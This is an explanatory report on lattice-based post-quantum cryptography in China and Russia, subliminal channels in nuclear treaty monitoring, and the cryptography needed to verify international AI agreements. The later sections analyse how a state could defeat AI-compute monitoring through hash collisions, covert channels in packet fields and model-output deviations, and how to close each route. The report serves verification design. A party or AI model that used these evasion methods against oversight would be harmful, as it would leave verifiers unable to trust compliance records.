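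The running time of earlier attacks grows exponentially with n, the width of each block in the table, so doubling n roughly squares the work. The new algorithm's running time grows more like n^(log n). In the simplest case, raising n from 256 to 512 would increase the work from 2^64 steps to 2^81, whereas squaring it would give 2^128. These numbers only illustrate the growth, because the real exponent is much larger and increases with the number of blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

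Older attacks on ML-KEM need much less computation than that, and even they are far beyond practical reach. ML-KEM also doesn't grow in the way that favours the new algorithm, because its stronger versions use more blocks and keep n at 256. Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

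Still, the result is stronger evidence for Wang Xiaoyun's argument than anything available when she made it. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security, and mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. It expects the quantum algorithm to improve soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break.

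A failed search is hard to interpret without knowing how thorough it was, and CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they try and how much effort they spend. Unstructured schemes also share most of their foundations with structured ones. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, posted a quantum algorithm that would have solved a wide range of LWE problems, with or without structure. About a week later other researchers found an error that he could not fix. If the algorithm had been correct, removing the structure would not have been a reliable defence.

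Chinese researchers also test how hard LWE is in practice. According to Anhui News' *Chinese Team Breaks International Record in Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a team from China Telecom Quantum Group and two Shanghai universities solved two instances of the LWE Challenge, a public set of test problems, in August 2026 and broke its record. The test problems are much smaller than those in real schemes. They have no ring structure, so progress on them is relevant to Scloud+ and FrodoKEM as well as ML-KEM.

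The claim of "security degradation" is therefore right about how attacks scale, but nobody has shown a practical loss of security in ML-KEM. CIRG advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum algorithms, to choose the highest security level that is practical for them, and to mix schemes with different foundations. It also wants NIST and other bodies to standardise a wider range of designs, even less efficient ones. These could include an unstructured scheme from NGCC, regardless of its country of origin.

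### Chinese products already use NIST's algorithms

Chinese companies have started making post-quantum products without waiting for NGCC. Yuchen Wang reported in October 2025 that their chips, servers and security modules mainly supported NIST's standards. Alibaba's cloud business, for instance, had a test version of a server that offered ML-KEM and two NIST signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Ant Group's cryptographic library, Tongsuo, can use ML-KEM alongside SM2.

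In August 2026 state-owned companies and Shanghai Jiao Tong University launched a project around the PQMagic library. By October 2025 the library already included the American standards ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, as well as Aigis and a Chinese variant of SLH-DSA's underlying design. ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026) nonetheless presents the project as Beijing's answer to the American standards.

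The country that standardizes an algorithm is also a poor guide to who designed it. NIST chose ML-KEM, but a largely European team developed it, and Wang lists Jintai Ding of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University among its inventors. Ding also co-designed UOV and SNOVA, two of the nine signature schemes still in NIST's competition.

Chinese firms consider the NIST algorithms good enough to sell in commercial products, but that does not show that the Chinese government trusts the algorithms with anything important. Critical infrastructure needs algorithms that the state has reviewed, so a product that offers only ML-KEM probably could not be used there.

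### Russia's candidates

Technical Committee 26 has a working group for post-quantum algorithms, and its members come mostly from Russian companies, universities and state bodies. It has not held an open international competition. Two of its best-known candidates are the signature schemes Hypericum and Shipovnik. Neither can set up a shared key, so Russia needs a separate key encapsulation mechanism (KEM).

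Hypericum builds signatures from a hash function. In the simplest scheme of this kind, the signer creates two random secrets for each bit of a message and publishes their hashes. The signer then reveals the first secret of each pair to sign a 0, or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed secrets and comparing the results with the published hashes. But each pair of secrets is safe for only one signature, so practical schemes join huge numbers of these one-time keys in trees of hashes, with a single short public key at the top.

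Hypericum follows SPHINCS+, the mainly European design that NIST standardised as SLH-DSA, but uses Streebog as its hash function. The open questions about Streebog's S-box therefore apply to Hypericum too. The 2014 second-preimage attack on Streebog-512 is less relevant, because it needs an impossibly long message and Hypericum mostly hashes short strings. Signatures of this type are large, at 7,856 bytes for the smallest version of SPHINCS+ compared with 64 for SM2.

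Shipovnik relies on error-correcting codes. Its public key contains a random table of bits and the XOR of a small number of columns that the signer chose secretly. An attacker has to work out which columns the signer chose. Cryptographers have studied this problem for decades and know no fast way to solve it, even with a quantum computer. Shipovnik's table, like FrodoKEM's, has no special structure.

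The signer proves knowledge of the columns without revealing them, using a method that Jacques Stern published in 1993. In each round, the signer masks and shuffles the secret selection and commits to three hashes. A challenge then determines which two the signer must open. Someone who does not know the secret can prepare for two of the three possible challenges, so they pass a round with probability 2/3 and all 219 rounds with probability below 2^-128. The signer computes the challenges by hashing the message and the commitments, so nobody else has to take part. The signature includes the answers for every round, which makes it tens of kilobytes long.

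The developers have published reference code for both schemes. Shipovnik's designers have also published a proof that, if the hash function behaves ideally, forging a signature is as hard as solving the decoding problem or finding a hash collision. Both schemes also build on methods that foreign cryptographers know well. This makes them easier to assess than Kuznyechik's bare specification was in 2015.

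Neither scheme had become a Russian national standard by the start of 2025. Even if the committee has approved one since, few people outside Russia have examined details such as the parameters and the changes to the original methods. NGCC's candidates drew more than a hundred public findings in three days, and nothing similar has happened to the Russian ones. Dozens of teams wanted to show that rival NGCC entries were weak, but outsiders have much less reason to attack the Russian candidates, which the committee develops itself.

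## How has nuclear verification dealt with cryptography that rivals must share?

From the 1970s, American weapons scientists planned to put monitoring instruments on Soviet soil. They expected the Soviet Union to ask what else the instruments might be transmitting, so they chose to leave the data readable and add a digital signature. The organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests adopted this method in 1999, using American algorithms. Under more recent proposals, a state could commit to a list of its weapons sites long before revealing it, but no treaty uses this approach yet.

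### A seismometer on the rival's soil

Under a ban on all nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have installed seismometers in the other's territory. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, called the country where an instrument stands the "host" and the country that relies on it the "monitor". The monitor worries that the host will replace the recording of an explosion with one from a quiet day, and the host worries that the monitor is also using the instrument to spy.

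Ordinary encryption helps only the monitor. The host cannot forge an encrypted reading, but it also cannot read one to check what the instrument is sending. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) describes a compromise called authentication without secrecy. The instrument adds an agreed pattern to each reading, such as 16 zeros after 48 bits of data, and encrypts the result. An encrypted block invented by the host has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

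When encryption uses a shared key, the monitor gives the host each message's key just after the instrument sends the message. The host then decrypts its copy and checks that it contains only the expected reading. If the host had the key earlier, it could encrypt a false reading, so it has to trust the monitor while the instrument sends each message.

Public-key cryptography, which academics published in 1976, removed the need for this temporary trust. The instrument keeps a private key, and the host gets the matching public key in advance. The host can check every message before letting it leave the country, but cannot forge one. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) describes a version in which a tamper-proof module signs each block of seismic data and sends it to both countries, and perhaps to the United Nations.

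A monitor that built the instrument might have kept a copy of the instrument's private key, and could then forge data showing an explosion to accuse the host. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposed chaining together two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody could then forge data undetected unless all the parties colluded. Simmons called this a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work, but he assumed that the sensor produced genuine data.

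### Hidden bits in a valid signature

Even if the host can read the data, the signature may contain a second message. In Simmons's simplest example, the instrument secretly has two private keys that match the same public key. It uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message correctly either way and sees nothing wrong. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

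Many signature schemes have room for hidden bits without any extra keys, because the signer chooses a new random number for each signature. One of them is ElGamal, a forerunner of the American standard DSA. Everyone knows a prime p and a base w. The signer has a private key d and publishes Q = w^d mod p. To sign a reading m, the signer picks a random number k and computes:

x = w^k mod p

y = (m − dx) / k mod (p − 1)

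The signature (x, y) is valid if Q^x × x^y equals w^m modulo p. An instrument can send a hidden number by using it as k.

For example, let p be 23, w be 5 and d be 6, so that Q is 8. The instrument's reading is 9, and the hidden number it will send is 7.

- **Signing:** x = 5^7 = 17 modulo 23, and y = (9 − 6 × 17) / 7 = 15 modulo 22.
- **The host's check:** 8^17 × 17^15 = 13 × 15 = 11 modulo 23, which equals 5^9, so the signature is valid.
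- **The monitor's decoding:** the monitor knows d, so it computes k = (9 − 6 × 17) / 15 = 7 modulo 22.

To send a 3 instead, the instrument would have produced the signature (10, 5), which is also valid for the reading 9. The host could find k by trying every power of 5 when the numbers are this small, but not with a prime of realistic size. If the monitor encrypts the hidden message first, the signature looks as random as any other.

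China's SM2 has the same property. In the earlier worked example, the private key was 7 and the signature was (11, 13). Anyone who knows the key can recover the signer's "random" number by computing 13 + (11 + 13) × 7 = 181, which is 10 modulo 19. A full-size SM2 signature can therefore hide almost 256 bits. An American ECDSA signature on a curve of the same size can hide as many, so a host gains nothing here by insisting on its own country's standard.

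In these examples, whoever reads the hidden bits has the private key and could also forge signatures. Needing the key is no obstacle for a monitor that built the instrument. *The Newton Channel* (Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, 1996) showed that ElGamal signatures can carry many hidden bits even if the signer keeps the private key to itself. It also found that DSA's design minimises this kind of abuse, contrary to a popular belief that it does the opposite.

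Simmons's second example used a faster signature scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir. He considered it the most practical option, but the mathematician John Pollard broke it within a week of Simmons's talk. If a treaty had specified this scheme, the host could soon have forged readings.

### The missile shell game

Simmons discovered subliminal channels while examining a plan that the United States was considering in 1978. The plan was meant to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*).

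ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells an earlier account by Simmons. Trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos, with some trucks carrying dummies. A sealed unit in each silo, built to a design both countries had agreed on, would detect whether a missile was there. It would send an authenticated answer, labelled with a serial number that only the Americans could match to a silo. More than 100 "missile" answers would mean the United States had broken the agreement.

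The Soviet Union was to build the cryptographic module inside each unit. After experts had approved the protocol, Simmons saw that this module could hide information about the missile's location in its responses. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000, and two would narrow the search to about 250. The NSA agreed that this method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent.

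According to Simmons, the United States dropped the shell game because of its cost. A reader of the blog doubted some of the background because the SALT II treaty did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles, and the blogger wondered whether Simmons had confused them with the later MX missile. The weakness does not depend on the type of missile. The Americans had reviewed the sensor and the visible answers, but they planned to let their rival supply the algorithm that turned the sensor's readings into those answers.

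### Closing the channel

One remedy is to let the host help choose the random number. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, gives a procedure for DSA. The device picks a secret number k′ and sends the host u = g^k′, where g is a public base. The host replies with its own random number, k″, and the device must sign with the product k′k″. From u and k″, the host can calculate the correct first half of the signature and reject any other, so the device can no longer put a message there.

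The host can, however, because it sees u before choosing k″ and can try different values until the signature contains the bits it wants. About a thousand attempts would let it choose ten bits. Simmons called this the "Cuckoo's Channel". The host could not do this if it had to commit to k″ before seeing u. The host also cannot prove to a third party afterwards that the signature was clean.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the host alter the messages as they pass through. The device proves that a message is genuine by answering random questions from the monitor, rather than by signing it. In each round, the device sends a number, receives random bits as the question and returns an answer that depends on its private key. The host checks the answer, then multiplies the number and the answer by matching random factors of its own. This removes any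 message hidden in the device's choices, and the monitor can still verify the result. The monitor could also hide instructions to the device in its questions, so Desmedt had the host and the monitor choose the questions jointly, using a commitment.

A device can still leak a little information. It can convey one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which makes the host stop the exchange, but the host notices. It might also vary the timing or strength of its signal. The host can limit this leakage by recording each message and resending it from its own equipment on a fixed schedule.

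A simpler option is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, since the device then has nothing to choose. Some versions of RSA have this property, but a large quantum computer would break them, as it would SM2.

### What the test-ban network uses

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Sandia had already built equipment for digitally signing treaty-monitoring data. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a module based on NIST's Digital Signature Standard. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key methods for the test-ban network because many countries would take part, and advised authenticating the data at every critical station. The signatures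 also needed a system for issuing and managing keys, and Craft (1997) proposed one in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*.

The CTBTO's secretariat adopted the American standard in 1999, according to *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* (Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, 2019). The standard originally specified DSA, with keys of up to 1,024 bits, and the hash function SHA-1, both designed by the NSA. Russia and China both have stations in the network, so this is a rare case of rival states relying on one country's algorithms.

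The CTBTO's monitoring network is a weaker precedent than it looks, because host states own and operate the stations. The CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* (2026) teaches operators to generate their stations' key pairs. A host has much less reason to fear hidden bits when no foreign government holds the signing key. A forger would also gain less than in Simmons's scenario, because many stations would record a large explosion, and anyone who forged one station's data would still have to explain the data from the others.

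The algorithms were slow to change. By 2005, Wang Xiaoyun's team had shown that SHA-1 was weaker than intended. The secretariat eventually planned a gradual move to ECDSA. In 2018, it tested the new signatures at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine, 19 years after the original algorithms were chosen. Hardware supply was also a problem. In 2017, the maker of the preferred signing device, which cost more than €1,000, announced that it would stop production. The secretariat then added support for a €56 smart card and tested it in Germany.

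On-site inspections also raise the question of who should be able to verify the data. Mukhortova and Afonin (2025), in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, suggest signatures that only the CTBTO's servers and the inspected state can check. Another type would let inspectors convert a restricted signature into an ordinary public one if they had to defend themselves against blackmail.

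Some nuclear monitoring still uses shared keys. According to Coram, Hymel and colleagues in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, Sandia's first generation of remote monitors for safeguards used them for both authentication and encryption. Safeguards check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material. Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, lists stricter principles for a later Sandia sensor: it signs all data at the source, numbers every message so that a missing one leaves a gap, and destroys its private key if it detects tampering.

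### A declaration in escrow

A signed sensor reading is of little use if a state will not say where its weapons are. The United States has asked North Korea for a full list of its nuclear sites, but it could also use that list to choose bombing targets if talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed that North Korea commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it one site at a time. It built on *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), which explored the idea for warhead inventories.

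The procedure has five steps.

1. **Divide the map.** A grid with a spacing of one arc minute, roughly a mile, covers the country with 151,200 points. Each point has an 18-bit address.
2. **Commit to every point.** North Korea writes an entry for each point, either describing a site or recording that there is none, and hashes it. The entry for a site includes one random number from North Korea and another from the inspectors, which proves that the entry is not older than their number. It also contains the site's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of a more sensitive record of its warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium.
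3. **Combine the hashes.** North Korea hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. It publishes only this last value, which is 256 or 512 bits long and would fit on a piece of paper.
4. **Open one site.** Before an inspection, North Korea reveals the entry for that site and the 18 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the published value. With a 256-bit hash, these take up 576 bytes. Inspectors can then confirm that the site was on the original list, and they learn nothing about the others. North Korea can keep the inventory sealed until later.
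5. **Challenge an omission.** If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates. North Korea opens that point. If the list includes the site, inspectors can visit later as planned. Otherwise, a special inspection has to show that nothing forbidden is happening there.

The random numbers are necessary because opening one entry also reveals the hash of its neighbour. Without them, the United States could hash the standard text for an empty point and see whether the result matched. The random numbers do not prevent North Korea from leaving a site off the list, so the escrow still needs satellites or other intelligence to find places worth challenging.

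Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side could propose a hash function it trusts. The parties would combine the two so that the result has each necessary property if at least one of the functions has it. The paper cites existing theory on how to do this and uses an American standard, SHA3-256, in its illustrations. If doubts arose later, the state could make new commitments with a different combination.

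A note in the paper treats collision resistance and second-preimage resistance as the same thing, but the difference affects this choice. North Korea writes the entries, so it could look for two versions with the same hash before publishing anything. A collision attack discovered ten years later would not help it change an old entry, which would require a second preimage. The main danger to the declaration's honesty is therefore an attack that the declaring state already knows when it commits.

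Later proposals go further. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a "Warhead Passport" for tracking individual warheads, which combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that a state could show that its records obey a treaty's limits without revealing them. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, returns to the missile shell game. A state would commit to a declaration about its silos, a public source of random numbers would select some of them, and the state would show satellites that those silos were empty. The silos would contain no foreign device, so a rival would have no signature in which to hide anything.

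### Equipment that both sides build

Measuring a warhead directly is harder, because the raw measurements reveal its design. British and Norwegian researchers worked together from 2007 on a detector that analyses a warhead's radiation internally and shows only a green or red light. When both sides design such equipment, each can examine the plans. They can also build several identical units and let inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. If there are ten units and the inspectors dismantle the nine they do not use, a cheat has at most a 10 per cent chance of getting a rigged unit into service unnoticed. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a related device, the Red Box, which signs monitoring data and passes it to the host. The host can review the data and black out secrets before forwarding it, and the monitor can still confirm that the rest is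 authentic. Random selection, like Cankaya's comparison of separately built devices, does not protect against a weak algorithm.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A recording device on a data centre's network cable poses much the same political problem as the seismometer, since the verifier needs genuine records and the prover needs to know that the device reveals nothing else. Under Cankaya's proposal, the prover keeps the recordings, so it can recompute and check every hash. The signatures are harder to check, and a device that produced one SM2 or ECDSA signature per second could leak about 2.8 megabytes a day through them. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about a thousand years, but an encryption key would leak in a second or two. The nuclear remedies for subliminal channels therefore apply directly.

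A seismometer that takes 40 readings of 24 bits per second in each of three directions produces 2,880 bits per second, while a single 400-gigabit network link can carry about 140 million times as much. No host could review and redact that much traffic as it might with a Red Box, which is a good reason to let only commitments to the traffic leave the building.

Missile silos also stay in place for decades, while companies replace their AI chips every few years and their software far more often. A hash function can stay the same, so these changes are mainly a problem for the devices around it. But AI tools are speeding up cryptanalysis, so an agreement on AI might not have 19 years to replace an algorithm that failed.

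The largest difference may be that data-centre traffic contains commercial secrets. Seismic readings are not secret from anyone, so Simmons could let the host read everything. Data-centre traffic belongs to companies and their customers, who may fear a competitor as much as a foreign government and who take no part in the negotiations. The harm from a leak would also last longer. If the Soviet Union had learned where a missile was, the Americans could have moved it, but a company cannot take back a copied model.

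## What does AI verification need from cryptography, and who gains if it is weak?

Above all, AI verification needs a hash function for which the prover, the state being inspected, cannot find collisions. A state that could find them could run forbidden AI jobs and show inspectors harmless records with the same hashes. Weaknesses that expose the recorded data would mainly help the verifier. Chips are probably a harder problem than algorithms, because neither side can inspect a rival's chip thoroughly enough to trust it.

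### How the checking would work

Suppose the United States and China agreed that their companies would run only approved AI models. A customer sends a question to a Chinese data centre, and a model there answers it. In Cankaya's design, the question and answer pass through a network tap, a recording device on the cable, along with all other traffic. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and sends a signed hash of each group to the American verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed similar "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic.

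The hashes leave through an optical fibre with a splitter, which gives the Chinese side an identical copy to check against its own recording. Chinese equipment then re-sends the hashes on its own schedule, so the tap cannot leak information through small delays. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Each side records the arrival times itself.

The company stores the traffic and a list of what each range of hashes contains. When the verifier challenges some of the hashes, the matching traffic goes into the sealed evaluation environment, where the prover, the verifier and a third party each have their own computers. These computers check that the traffic matches the hashes, then rerun the model to see whether it gives the same answer. They also check whether the model was on the approved list. If all the computers agree, the verifier receives a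 minimal result, perhaps just a list of the hashes that passed.

The verifier needs to check only a tiny share of the traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover who falsifies one record in 1,000, whether the data centre produces a million records or a trillion.

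A check can fail even if nobody cheated, for example because a disk broke, so the two states would have to agree on how many lost records to tolerate. A prover could then use that allowance to hide forbidden work without breaking any cryptography.

### Alternatives that rely on different cryptography

AI chips could instead report on themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that sign a certificate for each job, stating which model, data and code produced the result. This would give the verifier more detail than a network cable can, but a forged certificate could hide a job completely. The verifier would also have to trust the chip's designer, which normally has the authority to sign software updates. In 2025, the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) project proposed putting a separate checking processor beside the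 AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. That processor could be simpler and easier to inspect, but both sides would still have to trust it.

Cankaya's fallback is to replace the evaluation environment with zero-knowledge proofs, so that none of the verifier's devices would handle the records. These proofs take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens (word fragments). But random sampling limits the total computation. For a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips dedicated to proofs could cover about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

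Some proof systems need secret starting numbers, and anyone who keeps a copy of them can prove false statements. The secret number behind the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG posed a similar danger. Other proof systems, such as zk-STARKs, need no such secret and should also resist quantum computers, but their proofs are larger.

### Who gains from each weakness?

| Function | Purpose | Weakness | Who gains |
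|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment: binding | Fixes the recorded traffic | Collisions or second preimages | Prover, who can swap records |
| Commitment: hiding | Keeps the traffic secret | Records that the verifier can guess | Verifier, who learns secrets |
| Signature | Shows which tap produced a hash | Forgery | Prover, who can replace hashes, or a verifier who invents one to accuse the prover |
| Random sampling | Chooses the records to check | Predictable choices | Prover, who keeps those records clean |
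| Device attestation | Shows what software a device runs | Misuse of the chip maker's key | Whichever state controls the chip maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows compliance without revealing the record | False proofs, or proofs that leak | Prover if false, verifier if they leak |
| Encryption | Protects data on its way elsewhere | Someone else can read it | Verifier and outside spies |

Each state would prove its own compliance and check its rivals' compliance, so a cryptographic weakness known to only one state could help it in both roles.

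Signatures matter most if the hashes have to be sent abroad. Cankaya leaves open where the verifier's equipment would stand. If it stood next to the tap, both sides would store the same hashes at once, and a forged list would not match the other side's copy. If the hashes first went abroad, the prover might drop some on the way. Cankaya suggests the taps could sign a running summary of all their hashes, so that a missing one would be detectable. But signatures bring back the hidden channel that Simmons found in treaty instruments.

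The verifier needs to keep its choice of samples secret only until the prover has committed to the records. A prover who knew the choice earlier could break the rules in all the other records, and the verifier would find nothing, however many samples it checked.

The taps also need random numbers that neither side controls. Internet packets contain fields that the sender can fill almost freely, such as the port number. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the example of a sender who uses port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1. At 1,000 connections per second, this would get about 10 megabytes of hidden data past the tap each day. A device therefore overwrites these fields with numbers that the two sides produce jointly, by each committing to a number and XORing the two. If the prover could change its number after seeing the other side's, it could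 control the result and still send its hidden message.

With device attestation, a device hashes its software and signs the result. If an American company controlled the keys for chips in a Chinese data centre, the United States might use them to install spying software. In an American data centre, the same keys could help the United States hide a violation from China. Cankaya avoids much of this problem by making the taps non-programmable.

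Cankaya's system needs little encryption because the recordings never leave the data centre. But some designs put the tap where the traffic is already encrypted. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the verifier's device records commitments to encrypted traffic. If a prover later supplies the key for that traffic, it must not be able to choose between two keys that decrypt it differently. AES-GCM, a very common way of using AES on the web, does not prevent this. In 2018 researchers made an encrypted file that opened as an abusive picture for its recipient and as a harmless one in a report to Facebook. The encrypted file and its hash are the same in both cases, so even a perfect hash function would not detect the swap, and the prover has to commit to the key as well.

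### What would a collision cost?

A prover that wants to send the output of a forbidden model out of its data centre needs two records with the same hash, the real one that passes through the tap and a harmless one to show later. It must prepare both in advance, because matching a hash that the tap has already sent would require finding a second preimage.

The simplest method is to make 2^128 versions of each record, by changing spaces or unused bytes, and look for a match between the two sets. Each of the 2^256 possible pairs has a 2^-256 chance of matching, so the prover succeeds about 63% of the time. The method takes 2^129 hashes. At 200 trillion hashes per second, the speed *Fingerprinting* assumes for a Bitcoin-mining chip, a million chips would need more than 100 billion years.

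Someone who knew a shortcut might need far less computation. For SHA-1, the best published attack that lets the attacker choose how both records begin takes about 2^63.4 steps. If a similar attack worked on the tap's hash function, and one chip could run it at the same speed, that chip would find a collision in about 17 hours.

The harmless record would also have to pass the re-run. An attack like the one on SHA-1 leaves some random-looking bytes in both records, and the prover would have to explain why an approved model produced them. The prover might claim that a customer asked the model to repeat a string of characters. Screening software could look for such requests, but only if its programmers anticipated the trick.

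The damage depends on how much traffic each hash covers, since one collision can replace a whole group of packets. To copy out a one-terabyte model, the prover would need 1,000 collisions if each hash covered one gigabyte, and 1,000 chips using the shortcut could find them in 17 hours. If each hash covered only 100 packets of 1,500 bytes, the prover would need 6.7 million collisions, which would take the same chips about 13 years.

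The tap could make prepared collisions useless by beginning each hash with a random number that the prover learns only after the traffic has passed. The prover would then have to find a match afterwards, which nobody can do in practice even for SHA-1. The number has to come at the start because SHA-256 and SM3 process data in order. If two records of the same length have already led to the same internal state, they will still have the same hash after the same number is added at the end. The two sides could produce the number jointly, so that the tap could not use it to send a hidden message.

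### What could the verifier guess?

A verifier cannot reverse a sound hash function, but it can guess a record, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready, in a packet whose other text is fairly predictable. If the tap hashed each packet separately, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities for each one and recover the whole answer.

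Longer records are harder to guess from their hashes. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, one mining chip could try 5.2 × 10^20 records in a month, enough to cover every possible sequence of three tokens. Real text is more predictable, so if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, the same chip could cover every plausible sequence of six. The paper proposes sending at least ten tokens at a time or having each hash cover about 100 packets.

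This guessing works even against a perfect hash function. A more direct remedy would be for the prover to add a secret random number to each record, as North Korea would under the escrow proposal, and reveal it only inside the evaluation environment. The tap would receive the number but could not send it out.

The size of a hash also limits what a badly broken hash function could reveal. A 256-bit hash carries at most 32 bytes of information, which is 16% of a 200-byte packet but only 0.16% of a group of 100 such packets. Large groups therefore protect the prover's secrets better, but they also let the prover hide more with a single collision. If the tap started each hash with an unpredictable number, large groups would be safer for the verifier too.

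A weak hash function would harm the verifier more than the prover. The prover can protect its secrets with random numbers and large groups, and a verifier that could make collisions would gain little from them in that role, because it does not write the records. It would therefore be reasonable to give the verifier more say in which hash function the taps use.

### How long does each protection have to last?

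A cryptographic commitment has to stay binding until the audit closes, and hiding for as long as the data remains sensitive. In Cankaya's design, the verifier can challenge old records for as long as both sides keep the hashes and the traffic, so future software could detect tricks that today's software misses. In the worst case, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing roughly €22.5 million.

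If the states closed the audit of 2028's records in 2033, a prover would then gain nothing by swapping those records and could delete its recordings. But it could not make the verifier delete the hashes. The verifier could keep guessing what data produced them, using faster computers and better language models, perhaps for decades. A customer's medical questions could still be sensitive by then, even if a model from 2028 were worthless.

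Binding has to be strongest when the tap makes the commitment. As with the North Korean escrow, a collision attack discovered later would not help a prover cheat on old records. But a prover who discovered an attack in 2032 could cheat on every record from then on, and the verifier would not know when to stop trusting the hashes.

Encryption needs to stay secure for as long as hiding does, since a spy can record traffic now and decrypt it with a quantum computer later. Old signatures are less of a worry, because forging a 2028 signature in 2040 achieves nothing if both states already hold the same list of hashes. The commitments used to produce joint random numbers have to hold only until both sides reveal their numbers.

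### Why chips may be the harder problem

Cankaya treats any chip that a state did not make and assemble itself as untrusted, even after inspection. Researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. The altered chip has the same layout and no extra components, so even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to protect chips from design to manufacture and concludes that no single technique is sufficient.

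A published algorithm is easier to examine than a chip, because researchers everywhere can study the same specification. Two chips of the same model may differ, and inspecting one layer by layer destroys it. An attacker can also exploit the chip that runs a sound algorithm. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module in 2020. The time the module took to sign revealed its private key, although the signature algorithm was not at fault. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

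China publicly showed its suspicion of American chips in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia's chips could already be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote access or control, and the regulator published no evidence of any. On-chip verification would add functions much like the ones the regulator objected to, so China would probably resist it on American chips.

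In Cankaya's design, both sides have to inspect only simple parts such as enclosures, one-way links and optical splitters. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can check with a microscope. Each side relies on its own chips for everything else. This seems plausible for the taps, which do little more than hash data. The evaluation environment is harder to secure, because it runs large AI models and handles the prover's secrets unencrypted. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from it could matter.

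AI models' answers may leak more information than any flaw in a well-studied hash function. Re-running a model can give slightly different results, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations, and the prover can hide messages in them. *Fingerprinting* puts this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya argues that exact re-runs are possible if the prover logs details such as how many requests the chips processed together.

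### Which algorithms do the proposals name?

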